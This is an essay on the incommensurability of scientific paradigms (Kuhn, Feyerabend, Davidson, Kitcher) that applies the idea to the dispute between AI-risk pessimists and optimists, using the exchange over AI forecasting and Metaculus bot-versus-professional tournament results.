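# Incommensurable paradigms and the dispute between AI-risk pessimists and optimists

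## What Kuhn and Feyerabend claimed in 1962

People who write about advanced artificial intelligence disagree about whether it threatens human survival. AI-risk pessimists, often called "doomers" by others, think it has a substantial chance of killing humanity or permanently disempowering it, and some think this is nearly certain. AI-risk optimists think such a catastrophe is very unlikely or readily preventable. Views vary within both camps, especially among the optimists. Some optimists expect enormous benefits within a few years, while others expect AI to spread slowly, like any other technology, and these two groups agree about little except the danger. Pessimists and optimists have argued at length without reaching agreement. Some writers attribute this to a clash of "worldviews", which are sets of assumptions, vocabulary, methods and predictions that support one another, so that no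 single argument dislodges them.

That diagnosis has a precedent in the philosophy of science. In 1962 Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, and Paul Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, argued that rival scientific theories can be *incommensurable*, meaning they lack a common measure. The word comes from geometry, and its meaning there already rules out the most common misreading of the thesis.

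Suppose some unit fits exactly *m* times into the side of a square and exactly *n* times into its diagonal. If we use the largest such unit, *m* and *n* have no common factor. By Pythagoras's theorem, *n*² = 2*m*², so *n* is even and can be written as 2*k*. Then 4*k*² = 2*m*², so *m*² = 2*k*², and *m* is even too. But then *m* and *n* share the factor 2, which is a contradiction, so no such unit exists and the two lengths are incommensurable. They can't both be counted in whole units of the same size, but they can still be compared in other ways. The diagonal is longer than the side and shorter than one and a half sides, and the ratio between them, the square root of 2, can be calculated to as many decimal places as one likes. Howard Sankey, in *Incommensurability*, an overview he gave at a conference in 1999, warns that extending the term from lengths to theories leaves a good deal of room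 for interpretation, and Kuhn and Feyerabend extended it differently.

### Kuhn on problems, concepts and perception

Kuhn came to the idea of incommensurability through a puzzle about Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, as a graduate student in the 1940s he found passages in Aristotle's physics that seemed like nonsense, and he could not believe that such an able thinker had written them. The passages made sense once he took "motion" to include growth, decay and other kinds of change as well as change of place.

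His book describes how whole sciences go through changes of this kind. A *paradigm*, in the broad sense, is what a scientific community shares and works from: its achievements, concepts, methods and standards. (Kuhn also used the word for the model achievements alone. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (Sankey 1993) notes that many readers have remarked on this ambiguity.) *Normal science* is research that takes a paradigm for granted and works on the puzzles it leaves open. If some puzzles resist every attempt for long enough, scientists lose confidence, rival proposals appear, and the community may replace its paradigm, wholly or partly, with an incompatible one. Kuhn called such a replacement a *revolution*. He argued that during a revolution the two parties are always at least slightly at cross-purposes, because each argues from its own paradigm when the paradigm is what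 they are disputing. He attributed this to differences in their problems and standards, in their concepts, and in what they see.

Gravity is Kuhn's best example of a difference over standards. Seventeenth-century natural philosophers had fought to get rid of explanations that appealed to a body's hidden nature. Saying that a stone falls because it tends to fall had come to look like wordplay, and Molière mocked a doctor who explained opium's effect by its "dormitive potency". A proper explanation had to cite the size, shape, position and motion of small particles, which could act on one another only by contact. Newton then proposed that every particle of matter attracts every other, but he had no mechanism for the attraction. By the standards of the day, this was no better than saying that a stone tends to fall. Some people rejected the theory for that reason, while others, including Newton,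 looked for a mechanism. They never found one, but physicists could not do without the theory, and by the middle of the eighteenth century almost everyone had accepted attraction as a basic property of matter. Physicists had stopped asking what causes gravity, and the question returned only with Einstein's general relativity, which answered it.

Kuhn would not say that this lowered or raised standards, since he saw no standard outside both paradigms by which to judge. A follower of Descartes and a follower of Newton could agree about every observed orbit and still disagree about whether Newton had explained anything. Counting solved problems could not settle the matter either. No paradigm solves all of its own problems, and no two leave the same ones unsolved, so the two sides also have to decide which problems matter more to solve. Lavoisier's chemistry, for example, won even though it gave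 up its predecessor's explanation of why the metals are so alike.

Conceptual differences are harder to notice because the words stay the same. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the Earth stands still at the centre and the planets, which include the sun and the moon but not the Earth, travel round it. In Copernicus's astronomy, the planets travel round the sun, so the Earth becomes a planet, the sun stops being one, and the moon becomes a satellite. To a Ptolemaic astronomer, the claim that the Earth was a planet was close to a contradiction in terms. Kuhn similarly argued that the people who called Copernicus mad for claiming that the Earth moved were not simply wrong, because part of what they meant by "earth" was a fixed position. On his account, the Copernicans changed the meaning of "planet", not just which objects it covered, so that it could go on marking a useful distinction, and they had to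 change the meanings of "earth" and "motion" along with it.

Kuhn's strongest claim was that scientists with different paradigms see different things when they look at the same object. Most chemists before Lavoisier held that bodies burn because they are rich in phlogiston, a substance they release into the air. Joseph Priestley collected a gas in which things burned unusually well, and believed it was air with the phlogiston removed, which he called "dephlogisticated air". Lavoisier believed the same gas was a distinct substance, oxygen. Kuhn argued that Lavoisier *saw* oxygen where Priestley had seen dephlogisticated air, and that having learned to do so, he also saw a compound ore where Priestley had seen an elementary earth. He thought the ordinary view, that both men saw the same gas and interpreted it differently, understated the change. He compared it to a gestalt switch, the sudden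 flip by which a drawing of a duck becomes a drawing of a rabbit. Writers on AI have since borrowed the drawing to describe their own dispute.

Kuhn knew that comparing a paradigm change to a gestalt switch was shaky. Someone looking at the duck-rabbit can flip it back and forth, and can even learn to see only lines on paper. A scientist has nothing beyond eyes and instruments to check against, so Kuhn conceded that the psychological experiments could only be suggestive. His most quoted phrase is that the two sides "practice their trades in different worlds", and he admitted in the same sentence that he could not explain it further. This is the weakest part of the case, but the arguments about standards and concepts hold without it.

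### Feyerabend's narrower claim

Feyerabend had a narrower target than Kuhn and a more exact definition. Ernest Nagel and Carl Hempel, two leading philosophers of science of the time, held that a new theory explains an older one when the old laws can be deduced from the new ones without any word changing its meaning. Feyerabend argued that this deduction fails for very general theories, because a term gets its meaning from the principles that govern its use. If the new theory contradicts those principles, the old term cannot be defined in the new vocabulary, and no true empirical statement connects it to the new terms either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such theories *deductively disjoint*, meaning that neither follows from the other and that their predictions can neither formally agree with nor formally contradict each other, even when worded identically.

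Mass was one of his examples. In Newtonian physics a body's mass is a property it has by itself, whatever its motion. In relativity, as Feyerabend presented it, mass is a relation between the body and a frame of reference. If *m*₀ is the mass measured at rest, *v* the body's speed and *c* the speed of light, the moving body has the mass

*m* = *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

At low speeds the difference is tiny. The Earth travels round the sun at about 30 kilometres a second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and at that speed the formula adds about five parts in a billion. Newton's mechanics therefore seems to be just Einstein's mechanics applied to slow bodies.

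Kuhn and Feyerabend both denied that Newton's laws can be deduced from Einstein's. Kuhn granted that Einstein's laws, with the added condition that (*v*/*c*)² is much smaller than 1, yield equations of the same form as Newton's. But the symbols in those equations still stand for Einstein's space, time and mass. Newton's mass is conserved, whereas Einstein's can turn into energy. If the symbols are reread in Newton's sense, the equations become Newton's laws but no longer follow from Einstein's. The derivation therefore explains why Newton's laws worked so well for so long, but it does not deduce them. Feyerabend added that any exact definition of classical mass in relativistic terms would imply that light travels infinitely fast. Physicists today mostly use the word "mass" for *m*₀, which does not depend on motion, and this somewhat weakens Feyerabend's formulation. Kuhn's contrast between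 a conserved quantity and a convertible one still holds under the modern usage.

If incommensurable theories "may not possess any comparable consequences, observational or otherwise", as Feyerabend wrote, it is hard to see how an experiment could decide between them. The philosopher Dudley Shapere asked whether such theories are rivals at all, an objection recorded in Sankey's (2006) encyclopedia entry, also titled *Incommensurability*. Feyerabend thought the difficulty came from the mistaken view that a theory is tested by comparing it alone with the facts. He argued that a test should involve at least two theories, and took his example from the physics of heat.

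Classical thermodynamics describes heat and temperature without reference to molecules. Under its strict second law, no engine can keep running just by drawing heat from surroundings at a single temperature. Kinetic theory treats heat as the motion of molecules and allows small fluctuations that the strict law forbids. Feyerabend considered the two concepts of temperature incommensurable because the classical concept presupposes the strict law, and no such concept can be defined within kinetic theory.

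Brownian motion is the constant, irregular movement of tiny grains in a liquid. A grain keeps moving on heat it takes from the liquid, which breaks the strict law. But nobody could have discovered this by testing classical thermodynamics alone. An experimenter would have had to follow the grain's exact path, add up the changes in its kinetic energy and the energy it spent against the liquid's resistance, and then show that the liquid had lost the same amount in heat. No laboratory could make such measurements. Scientists already knew Brownian motion well, but it became evidence against the classical theory only after Einstein used the rival kinetic theory to calculate the motion's statistical properties and Jean Perrin's experiments confirmed his results. Feyerabend concluded that scientists should develop incompatible alternatives even to a theory that fits all the known facts, because otherwise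 they will not discover some of the facts that would refute it.

If the two sides have no neutral way to describe the result, they need something else to compare, and Feyerabend proposed behaviour. A theory predicts well if a robot with no sense organs, given only the theory and the starting conditions, would react to its surroundings just as trained observers do. Nobody has to agree about what the reactions mean. He granted that this test has a "subjective" element. He also called the theories in a crucial experiment "mutually inconsistent", although by his own account incommensurable theories have no consequences that could contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy resolves this by saying that the theories conflict over what exists. If the new theory is true, nothing corresponds to the old theory's concepts, so the two theories cannot both be true. That seems the best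 reading, and it also answers Shapere.

### Meaning, method and what neither man claimed

Sankey distinguishes two kinds of incommensurability. *Semantic incommensurability* means that theories cannot be translated exactly into each other because key terms, such as "planet" and "mass", differ in meaning or sort things differently. *Methodological incommensurability* means that the two sides lack shared standards, or a shared way to weigh them, that would oblige them to choose the same theory, as in the dispute over the cause of gravity. In 1962 Feyerabend meant only the semantic kind. He later attacked the idea of a fixed scientific method, but he did not present this as a claim about incommensurability. Kuhn meant both kinds and also included differences in perception, though he later narrowed the term to differences in meaning.

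The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. People who share all their standards may still talk past each other because "planet" covers different bodies for each of them, and learning each other's usage may be enough to fix this. It will not help people who use every word in the same sense but disagree about whether a theory of motion must explain what causes gravity.

Kuhn and Feyerabend also disagreed about how widely the thesis applies. Feyerabend confined it to theories so general that they bear on everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later denied that it applied to Ptolemy and Copernicus, which Kuhn considered a model case. Kuhn thought incommensurability could also occur in much smaller episodes, even in single unexpected discoveries.

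Neither Kuhn nor Feyerabend claimed that incommensurable theories cannot be compared, or that choosing between them is irrational. Many readers thought they had, and Kuhn had given them cause. He called changing paradigms a "conversion experience", and wrote that in the choice of a paradigm "there is no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community". He denied that either side could *prove* its case, but he thought it made sense to ask which of two theories fits the facts better. Neither Priestley's chemistry nor Lavoisier's fitted all the observations, and few chemists took more than a decade to decide that Lavoisier's fitted them better. Astronomers could compare Ptolemaic and Copernican predictions of where a planet would appear, whatever each side meant by "planet", and the greater precision of Kepler's tables did much to win them over to the Copernican side.

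Kuhn thought that unexpected predictions were especially persuasive. In his most dramatic example, Siméon Poisson opposed Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light but could still work out that it predicted a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disk, which seemed absurd. The physicist François Arago did the experiment and found the spot, and French resistance to the wave theory collapsed.

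## The objections of Davidson and Kitcher, and Kuhn's narrower thesis

The semantic kind of incommensurability drew the heavier criticism. The best-known objection came from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that anyone could state the idea clearly. His *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) criticises conceptual relativism, the view that people may organise experience by systems of concepts so different that what is real in one system is not real in another. Davidson called this "a heady and exotic doctrine" and argued that it loses its excitement once someone makes it intelligible.

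### Davidson's argument

Davidson begins by tying concepts to language. An English speaker and a German speaker can share a conceptual scheme because they can translate each other's sentences. On this view, people have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails. It might fail totally, so that no significant range of sentences can be translated, or partially, so that only some can.

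Davidson first considered total failure of translation, where some creatures make noises that nobody can translate at all. To say that a creature is asserting something, we have to credit it with quite specific beliefs and intentions, and Davidson thought it unlikely that we could do this without translating its words. If he was right, we would have no ground for calling the noises a language. He admitted that, put so briefly, this argument comes close to decreeing that only translatable noises count as speech, so he looked for some other mark of a language.

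One candidate is that a language organises the world. But organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and nobody would know how to organise the closet while leaving its contents alone. A language, too, can only organise things, and we can tell that it sorts them differently from ours only if we can pick out the same things ourselves. The other candidate is that a language, or the theory it expresses, fits experience. A theory that fits all possible evidence, past, present and future, is true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true yet untranslatable. Davidson denied that we understand truth well enough apart from translation to make sense of this. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of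 that statement translates the German sentence, so nobody could write such statements for a language that nobody could translate.

Partial failure is the more realistic case, and Davidson illustrated it with an example from sailing. Ketches and yawls are two-masted boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. A ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the boat, but if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he more probably uses the word "yawl" differently from you. You can't work out what he means without assuming something about what he believes, or the reverse. The only way to start is to suppose that he is right about most things, a policy philosophers call the *principle of charity*. Davidson thought interpreters need this principle because they can't identify any particular disagreement without assuming broad agreement.

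Davidson concluded that no evidence can force us to attribute a difference to someone's concepts rather than to their opinions. On his view, we can translate the Copernicans as having formed a new concept of a planet or a new belief about which bodies were planets, and there is no deeper fact about which translation is correct.

Davidson also observed that Kuhn is brilliant at describing science before a revolution, and that he does it in "our post-revolutionary idiom". The philosopher Hilary Putnam was blunter, and thought it "totally incoherent" to call Galileo's notions incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length.

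### Learning without translating

Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, replies that Davidson and Putnam misidentify which translation fails. Kuhn and Feyerabend held that the special vocabulary of one theory cannot be translated into the special vocabulary of another, not that it cannot be translated into English, which contains both. Medieval writers, for instance, used "impetus" for a force that keeps a moving body going. In Newton's mechanics, a body left alone keeps moving without any such force, so nobody can define "impetus" in Newton's terms. English can express both the medieval definition and the reason Newton's vocabulary cannot supply it, so there is no contradiction in describing old science in modern English.

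A second reply distinguishes understanding a language from translating it. Children learn a first language with no other language to translate it into, and adults can learn a second by living among its speakers. Kuhn (1983) built his defence on this distinction in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*. He used *translate* to mean replacing sentences with equivalents in a language one already has, and *interpret* to mean making sense of a text that at first seems unintelligible. A successful interpreter has learned a new language, but it remains an open question whether anyone can then translate that language into the old one.

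Sankey also objects to using charity to interpret scientific theories, since many past theories were profoundly mistaken. This objection is weaker, because Davidson allowed for errors that an interpreter can explain, and a chemist who was wrong about phlogiston was still right about metals, candles and mice.

The distinction between learning a language and translating it shows that a theory can be untranslatable without being unintelligible. But this defence depends on narrowing Kuhn's thesis. It assumes a large shared language around the terms that cannot be translated, and Davidson had himself granted that breakdowns in translation make sense when they are "local enough". The defence also does not answer Davidson's example of the boats. Fluency does not settle whether a historian who has learned to talk like a Ptolemaic astronomer should take "the Earth is not a planet" to express a different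 concept or a different opinion.

### Kitcher on what Priestley was breathing

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, also wanted to reject conceptual relativism, but he thought that showing its absurd consequences was not enough. Its critics also had to explain the historical evidence that Kuhn and Feyerabend had offered. Kitcher (1978), in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change*, recast the dispute as one about reference, or which things words pick out. A change of reference is harmless by itself, because if a perverse scientist systematically swapped his words around, his colleagues could work out the swap. The problem would be serious only if one side used words whose referents the other side had no way to specify.

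The language of the phlogiston theory looks like such a case. No single substance leaves every burning body, so "phlogiston", defined as the substance that does, refers to nothing, and "dephlogisticated air" ought to refer to nothing either. Yet Priestley reported that mice lived well in dephlogisticated air, and when he breathed some himself, he fancied that his chest felt "peculiarly light and easy". The gas that he and the mice breathed was oxygen.

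Kitcher's solution was to ask what Priestley was referring to each time he used the term, instead of looking for one modern equivalent. In his illustration, a millionairess named Eustacia Evergreen hires an impostor to lead her public life. When a deceived neighbour promises to introduce a guest to the famous Eustacia Evergreen, he means the millionairess, but when he announces that Eustacia has invited them skiing, he means the impostor, who issued the invitation. We can usually tell which woman he means by asking what led him to say what he said.

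Priestley's words work in the same way. He heated the red calx of mercury (mercuric oxide) and obtained mercury and a gas. He believed that a calx becomes a metal by absorbing phlogiston, so he concluded that the air left behind must be dephlogisticated. In that inference, the old definition fixes what "dephlogisticated air" means, and the term refers to nothing. When he went on to describe how the gas affected flames and mice, he was reporting on the gas he had handled, so there the term refers to oxygen. In each case the historian picks the reading that makes Priestley's reasoning sensible. Even "phlogiston" sometimes referred to something, because Priestley and the chemist Richard Kirwan for a time identified phlogiston with the gas we call hydrogen and used the word when recording that gas's properties.

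Kitcher called the set of events that normally give rise to a community's uses of a term its *reference potential*. The set for "dephlogisticated air" contained both the original definition and the encounters with oxygen. Phlogiston chemists moved freely between the two because they believed that both picked out the same substance. This gives a fairly exact sense to the complaint that a term is "theory-laden": its ordinary use depends on a hypothesis, and people who reject the hypothesis have to separate the different uses that the term combines. Lavoisier's side could do so because Priestley had openly stated the hypothesis. Kitcher adds that Kirwan and the French chemists communicated without apparent trouble in their exchanges, and that Henry Cavendish, another phlogiston chemist, offered a clear procedure for translating between his language and Lavoisier's.

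Kuhn replied that such a use-by-use rendering is not translation. According to *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kitcher treated preserving reference as the only requirement of a translation. When Priestley is rendered this way, his inference that the new gas is dephlogisticated air refers to a substance that does not exist, while his report that mice thrive in dephlogisticated air refers to oxygen. Priestley took both remarks to be about one thing, and the first helped to explain the second. A modern reader of the rendering finds two unrelated subjects and needs a commentary to see why anyone connected them.

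A translator also cannot solve the problem by defining "phlogiston" in a footnote. Kuhn points out, in a passage that Sankey quotes, that descriptions of what the word picks out use other words with no modern equivalent, such as "principle" and "element". Phlogiston was a principle, roughly an ingredient that gives bodies a characteristic quality, in this case the ability to burn. A student had to learn the three words together before using any of them.

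Kitcher replies that the loss does not prevent the chemists from arguing. He had already conceded that a theory may contain crucial terms whose reference potential no expression of its rival can match. But each side can still specify what the other is referring to on a given occasion, and that is enough to state where they disagree. Sankey, in *Translation Failure Between Theories*, traces this reply to the philosopher Israel Scheffler and notes that those who adopt it tend to care about comparison and say little about translation. Kuhn and Kitcher can therefore both seem right, because a historian who wants to know why Priestley's chemistry was coherent needs what Kuhn describes, while Kitcher's method is enough for a chemist deciding whether Priestley was mistaken.

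### The retreat to small groups of terms

By 1983 Kuhn was claiming much less than his readers had taken him to claim in 1962. He wrote that most terms shared by two incommensurable theories mean the same in both, and that problems of translation arise "only for a small subgroup of (usually interdefined) terms". He called this *local incommensurability* and insisted that it had been his original idea. Sankey finds little sign of it in the 1962 book, whose talk of scientists working in different worlds encouraged a stronger reading.

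Newtonian mechanics shows how the terms in such a group depend on one another. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn follows a student who already has words for bodies, places, times and speeds, and now has to learn "force", "mass" and "weight". The student learns to measure force with a spring balance, but the readings make sense only given two laws, one about equal and opposite forces and one about how far a spring stretches. Students usually learn "mass" through Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, so they learn what the word means and how the world behaves at the same time. They also have to give up older intuitions. Aristotelians and children treat a falling stone as a standard case of motion without force, whereas for a Newtonian a force is pulling it down.

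Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, narrowed the thesis again, to terms for kinds of things, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet". His main condition was that two kinds may not share members unless one is a subdivision of the other. For example, no dog is also a cat, and a community that met an animal that was both would have to redraw part of its classification, not just add a word. Ptolemy's planets and Copernicus's planets break this condition, since the two groups share Mars and Jupiter but neither contains all of the other.

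This lets Kuhn answer the objection that someone who has learned the old word "planet" could add it to modern English, which would make translation trivial. Kuhn replied that the old word cannot become an ordinary part of the language. A speaker who sorted the sky both ways at once would be using two overlapping kinds, so the old word has to be kept separate. People who learn it become "bilinguals, not translators", and must always remember which community they are talking to.

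Davidson said nobody could draw a line between differences of opinion and differences of concepts, and Kuhn's no-overlap rule is also the closest he comes to drawing one. Under this rule, two astronomers who disagree about the size of Mars differ in opinion, while two whose kinds of heavenly bodies overlap differ in concepts. The rule of thumb is useful, but it doesn't fully answer Davidson's objection. To establish how a speaker sorts things, an interpreter has to decide which of the speaker's sentences express a classification and which express a mistake, which is the same problem Davidson raised with his example of the ketch and the yawl.

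Kuhn's narrower thesis is defensible and rather mild. He illustrates it with an example from the linguist John Lyons, the English sentence "the cat sat on the mat". French has several words for floor coverings, among them *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*, and no single French sentence is true in exactly the same situations as the English one. In any particular case, though, a French speaker can say what the cat is sitting on. If scientific revolutions involve nothing worse, the parties may misunderstand each other for a while, but they can learn to understand each other.

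### Five values and no algorithm

Kitcher was careful to limit his conclusion. Scientists who can state their disagreement may still be unable to resolve it, because they may not agree about evidence or method. Kuhn took up that problem separately, after critics had accused him of reducing the choice between theories to "mob psychology". Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, an essay published in 1977, called this a total misunderstanding and listed five characteristics that scientists of all parties want in a theory:

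- *Accuracy*: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- *Consistency*: it contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories of related matters.
- *Scope*: its consequences reach well beyond what it was first meant to explain.
- *Simplicity*: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected.
- *Fruitfulness*: it leads to new phenomena, or to unnoticed relations among known ones.

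Scientists in different paradigms share these standards. That was a considerable concession from Kuhn, who had written in 1962 that no standard was higher than the assent of the relevant community. But he held that the five values do not amount to a procedure that would lead everyone to the same choice, because they conflict with each other and each is vague enough for reasonable people to apply it differently.

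The conflict arises even within accuracy alone. Lavoisier's theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the phlogiston theory had scarcely tried to do, while the phlogiston theory accounted for the likeness of the metals. Each theory was more accurate in one area, so chemists had to decide in which area accuracy mattered more. Accuracy gave astronomers even less guidance, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency clearly favoured Ptolemy, because a stationary Earth was part of the physics that explained how stones fall and how water pumps work.

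Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's by only one measure. Astronomers at the time mainly calculated where a planet would be on a given date, which took about the same amount of work in both systems, so they could fairly say that Copernicus had simplified nothing. His system did, however, need less apparatus to explain the broad pattern of the motions. Planets usually drift eastward against the stars, but sometimes they stop, go backwards for a while and then resume. Ptolemy needed two circles for each planet to produce these loops, a large one round the Earth and a small one whose centre moved along it. Copernicus needed only one, because the loops appear when the Earth and another planet pass each other as they orbit the sun.

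Venus is another example. It never strays far from the sun in the sky, and Ptolemy had to build this in by keeping the centre of its small circle in line with the sun. In Copernicus's system it follows from the size of the orbits. The radius of Venus's orbit is about 0.72 times that of the Earth's, so the greatest possible angle between Venus and the sun has a sine of 0.72, which makes it about 46 degrees. Kuhn thought this second kind of simplicity was vital to Kepler and Galileo. They and their opponents all preferred simple theories, and neither side had misused the word "simple".

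Samir Okasha argued against Kuhn that shared values cannot determine a choice of theory even in part. He adapted a proof by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed that no method of combining several rankings of three or more options into one meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Suppose the order of three theories is A, B, C by accuracy, B, C, A by simplicity, and C, A, B by scope. Then A ranks above B on two of the three values, B above C on two, and C above A on two, so following the majority of values doesn't pick out a best theory. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* answers Okasha by starting from the subjective elements that Kuhn had allowed. A more direct reply is that Arrow's result assumes each value supplies only an order. If scientists can also judge that A is far more accurate than B and only slightly less simple, and can compare those margins, the proof no longer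 applies. Scientists often do talk this way, though Kuhn expected them to differ over how the margins compare.

*Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to the word "values" because it suggests criteria that people choose as they please, so that two scientists with opposite values could simply agree to disagree. This is a fair warning about the word, but it does not describe Kuhn's scientists, who are particularly unwilling to give up predictive and explanatory power. Kuhn allows for a narrower kind of disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comparing theories is sometimes a matter of weighing values, which leaves room for rational disagreement.

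### Two tests for a dispute

Kuhn's two later accounts suggest separate tests for any dispute in which people seem to be talking past each other. One is whether each side can learn to state the other's view in a form the other would accept. Each should also be able to draw the right conclusions from that view, as Poisson did when he derived the bright spot from a theory of light he opposed. Critics need not state the view in their own vocabulary, since a bilingual person can understand both languages without being able to translate between them. People who fail the test have a misunderstanding to clear up, but if both sides pass and still disagree, their disagreement isn't due to differences of meaning.

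The other test asks whether the sides share standards but weigh them differently. This question is best asked first about cases in which neither side has a stake, because people in a dispute tend to give the most weight to the standard their own theory meets. If the sides share both the standards and the weights, they need better evidence or better reasoning. If they share only the standards, neither can prove the other irrational, but each can still give reasons that the other recognises as reasons, and new results can make one view the better supported, as Kepler's did for Copernicus's. Only if they shared no relevant standards would they be in the predicament that many readers found in Kuhn's 1962 book.

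## Do AI-risk pessimists and optimists misunderstand each other?

In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* (2025), Vox journalist Sigal Samuel describes going back and forth between two stories about AI. In the first, told in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI smarter than all of humanity would kill everyone. Yudkowsky has put the odds at 99.5 percent. In the second, AI is important in the way electricity was, and society adapts to it. Samuel trained in philosophy and can usually weigh an argument against its counterargument, but each story convinced her while she was reading it, and she couldn't hold both in mind at once. She compares this to looking at the duck-rabbit and infers that each side is offering a worldview and not just a set of arguments, though the headline says this only of the pessimists.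 She recommends taking both stories apart, because a false assumption or hidden value judgment is hard to spot from outside.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different lesson. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known statement of the second story, argues that AI's benefits and dangers arise when people put it to use, which happens slowly, so society has many chances to shape them. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that the parts of a worldview fit together so tightly that people with different worldviews struggle to communicate. They count vocabulary, which Samuel's list leaves out, and possibly values among these parts.

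Narayanan and Kapoor's example of failed communication is a reply by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and soon far surpasses people. The reply, AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), calls the disagreement "paradigmatic" and then argues against six of their theses. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that Alexander mostly talks past them. They declined to reply point by point, since they would probably end up talking past him too, and offered moderated conversations instead.

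"Worldview" is a looser word than "incommensurability", and using it does not establish that the two sides fail to understand each other. Samuel's experience suggests that a person can understand both, since she could see the duck and the rabbit by turns but found it hard to decide between them. Narayanan and Kapoor also overstate how much the parts of a worldview depend on each other. They warn that mixing their view with that of *AI 2027* risks an inconsistent hodgepodge, but they say in the same guide that one can coherently accept their arguments about the economy without their arguments about safety, because the two sets barely overlap.

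### The argument about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor say the difficulty is best illustrated by an exchange about whether AI can become much better than people at predicting events. Their original essay argued that few real-world tasks resemble chess, where computers are far better than people. In many other tasks, they wrote, people already perform close to the limit set by "irreducible error", the error that remains because events are partly random. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams, and especially when the teams have simple automated tools.

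In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander grants that forecasting ability has some limit but sees no reason to put it at the human level. He argues mostly from exceptional people and better methods. Around 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock began measuring forecasters' accuracy, and he eventually identified a small group of "superforecasters" who beat the previous best. Around 2015 the forecasting site Metaculus worked out how to weight many people's predictions so that the crowd did better than individuals. Anyone looking for the ceiling in 1980 would have put it at professional pundits, and in 2010 at lone superforecasters. Alexander ends with a biological argument, that evolution on the African savanna didn't select people for their scores in forecasting contests and so is unlikely to have brought them to the maximum.

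Narayanan and Kapoor quote this last passage and say that Alexander's reply focuses on biological limits, although a whole section of their essay denies that biology limits human ability. They argue that human ability comes from mastering tools, including AI, and will grow as tools improve. They ask whether Alexander thinks they expect a time traveller from the savanna to predict elections. He also stresses how much human performance has improved, and they are puzzled that he treats this as an objection, since it is central to their own view. After several readings, they still found it hard to tell where they and he disagreed.

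Each side misread the other. Alexander's point about the savanna works only against people who think evolution fixed human ability, a view his opponents had explicitly rejected. They mistook his closing paragraph for his main argument, though most of the section is about the methods and training that they count as part of human ability.

Both meanings are easy to put into English. One is what people can do with the brains they evolved, and the other is what trained people can do with the tools of their day. Readers can grasp either without learning a cluster of unfamiliar terms together, which students of phlogiston had to do. Once the two are kept apart, the substantive question left is how far the best human teams fall short of the most accurate forecasts anyone could make from the information available at a given date.

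Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters hardly fall short of the limit on predictive accuracy. They add that the limit moves, since better polling, for example, makes elections more predictable for everyone. The history Alexander describes still counts somewhat against them. Picking out the best forecasters and combining their predictions more cleverly both improved accuracy without any new information about the world, so earlier forecasters must have been some way below the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that trained teams have since closed the gap, a claim Alexander understands whether or not it is true.

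A broad definition of human ability could make the prediction impossible to disprove. If the definition includes everything that people do with AI, then AI can never outperform people who use it. The phrase "simple automated tools" prevents this, as long as nobody stretches "simple" to cover the most advanced forecasting systems.

By July 2026, a year after arguing about the savanna, Alexander understood Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction well enough to work with it. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* he quotes it in full, admits that he has thought about it for a long time without finding a decisive refutation, and calls it "a great test case". If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and stays there, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least for the near term. If it goes far beyond that level, he thinks people should expect the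 same in other skills. His suggestion that there may be "something special about the human level" doesn't quite match their view, because they think the level rises with people's tools. Even so, he had drawn a testable consequence from a view he rejects, as Poisson did with the bright spot.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

The test now has results from Metaculus, which runs tournaments where automated forecasters, or bots, compete against ten professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 tournament, both groups answered the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined each group's forecasts into a single team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two teams. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

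The ten best bots scored −20.03 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, a clear defeat by the professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is almost no evidence of which team is better, because more than nine times in ten, two equally good teams would differ by at least that much. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

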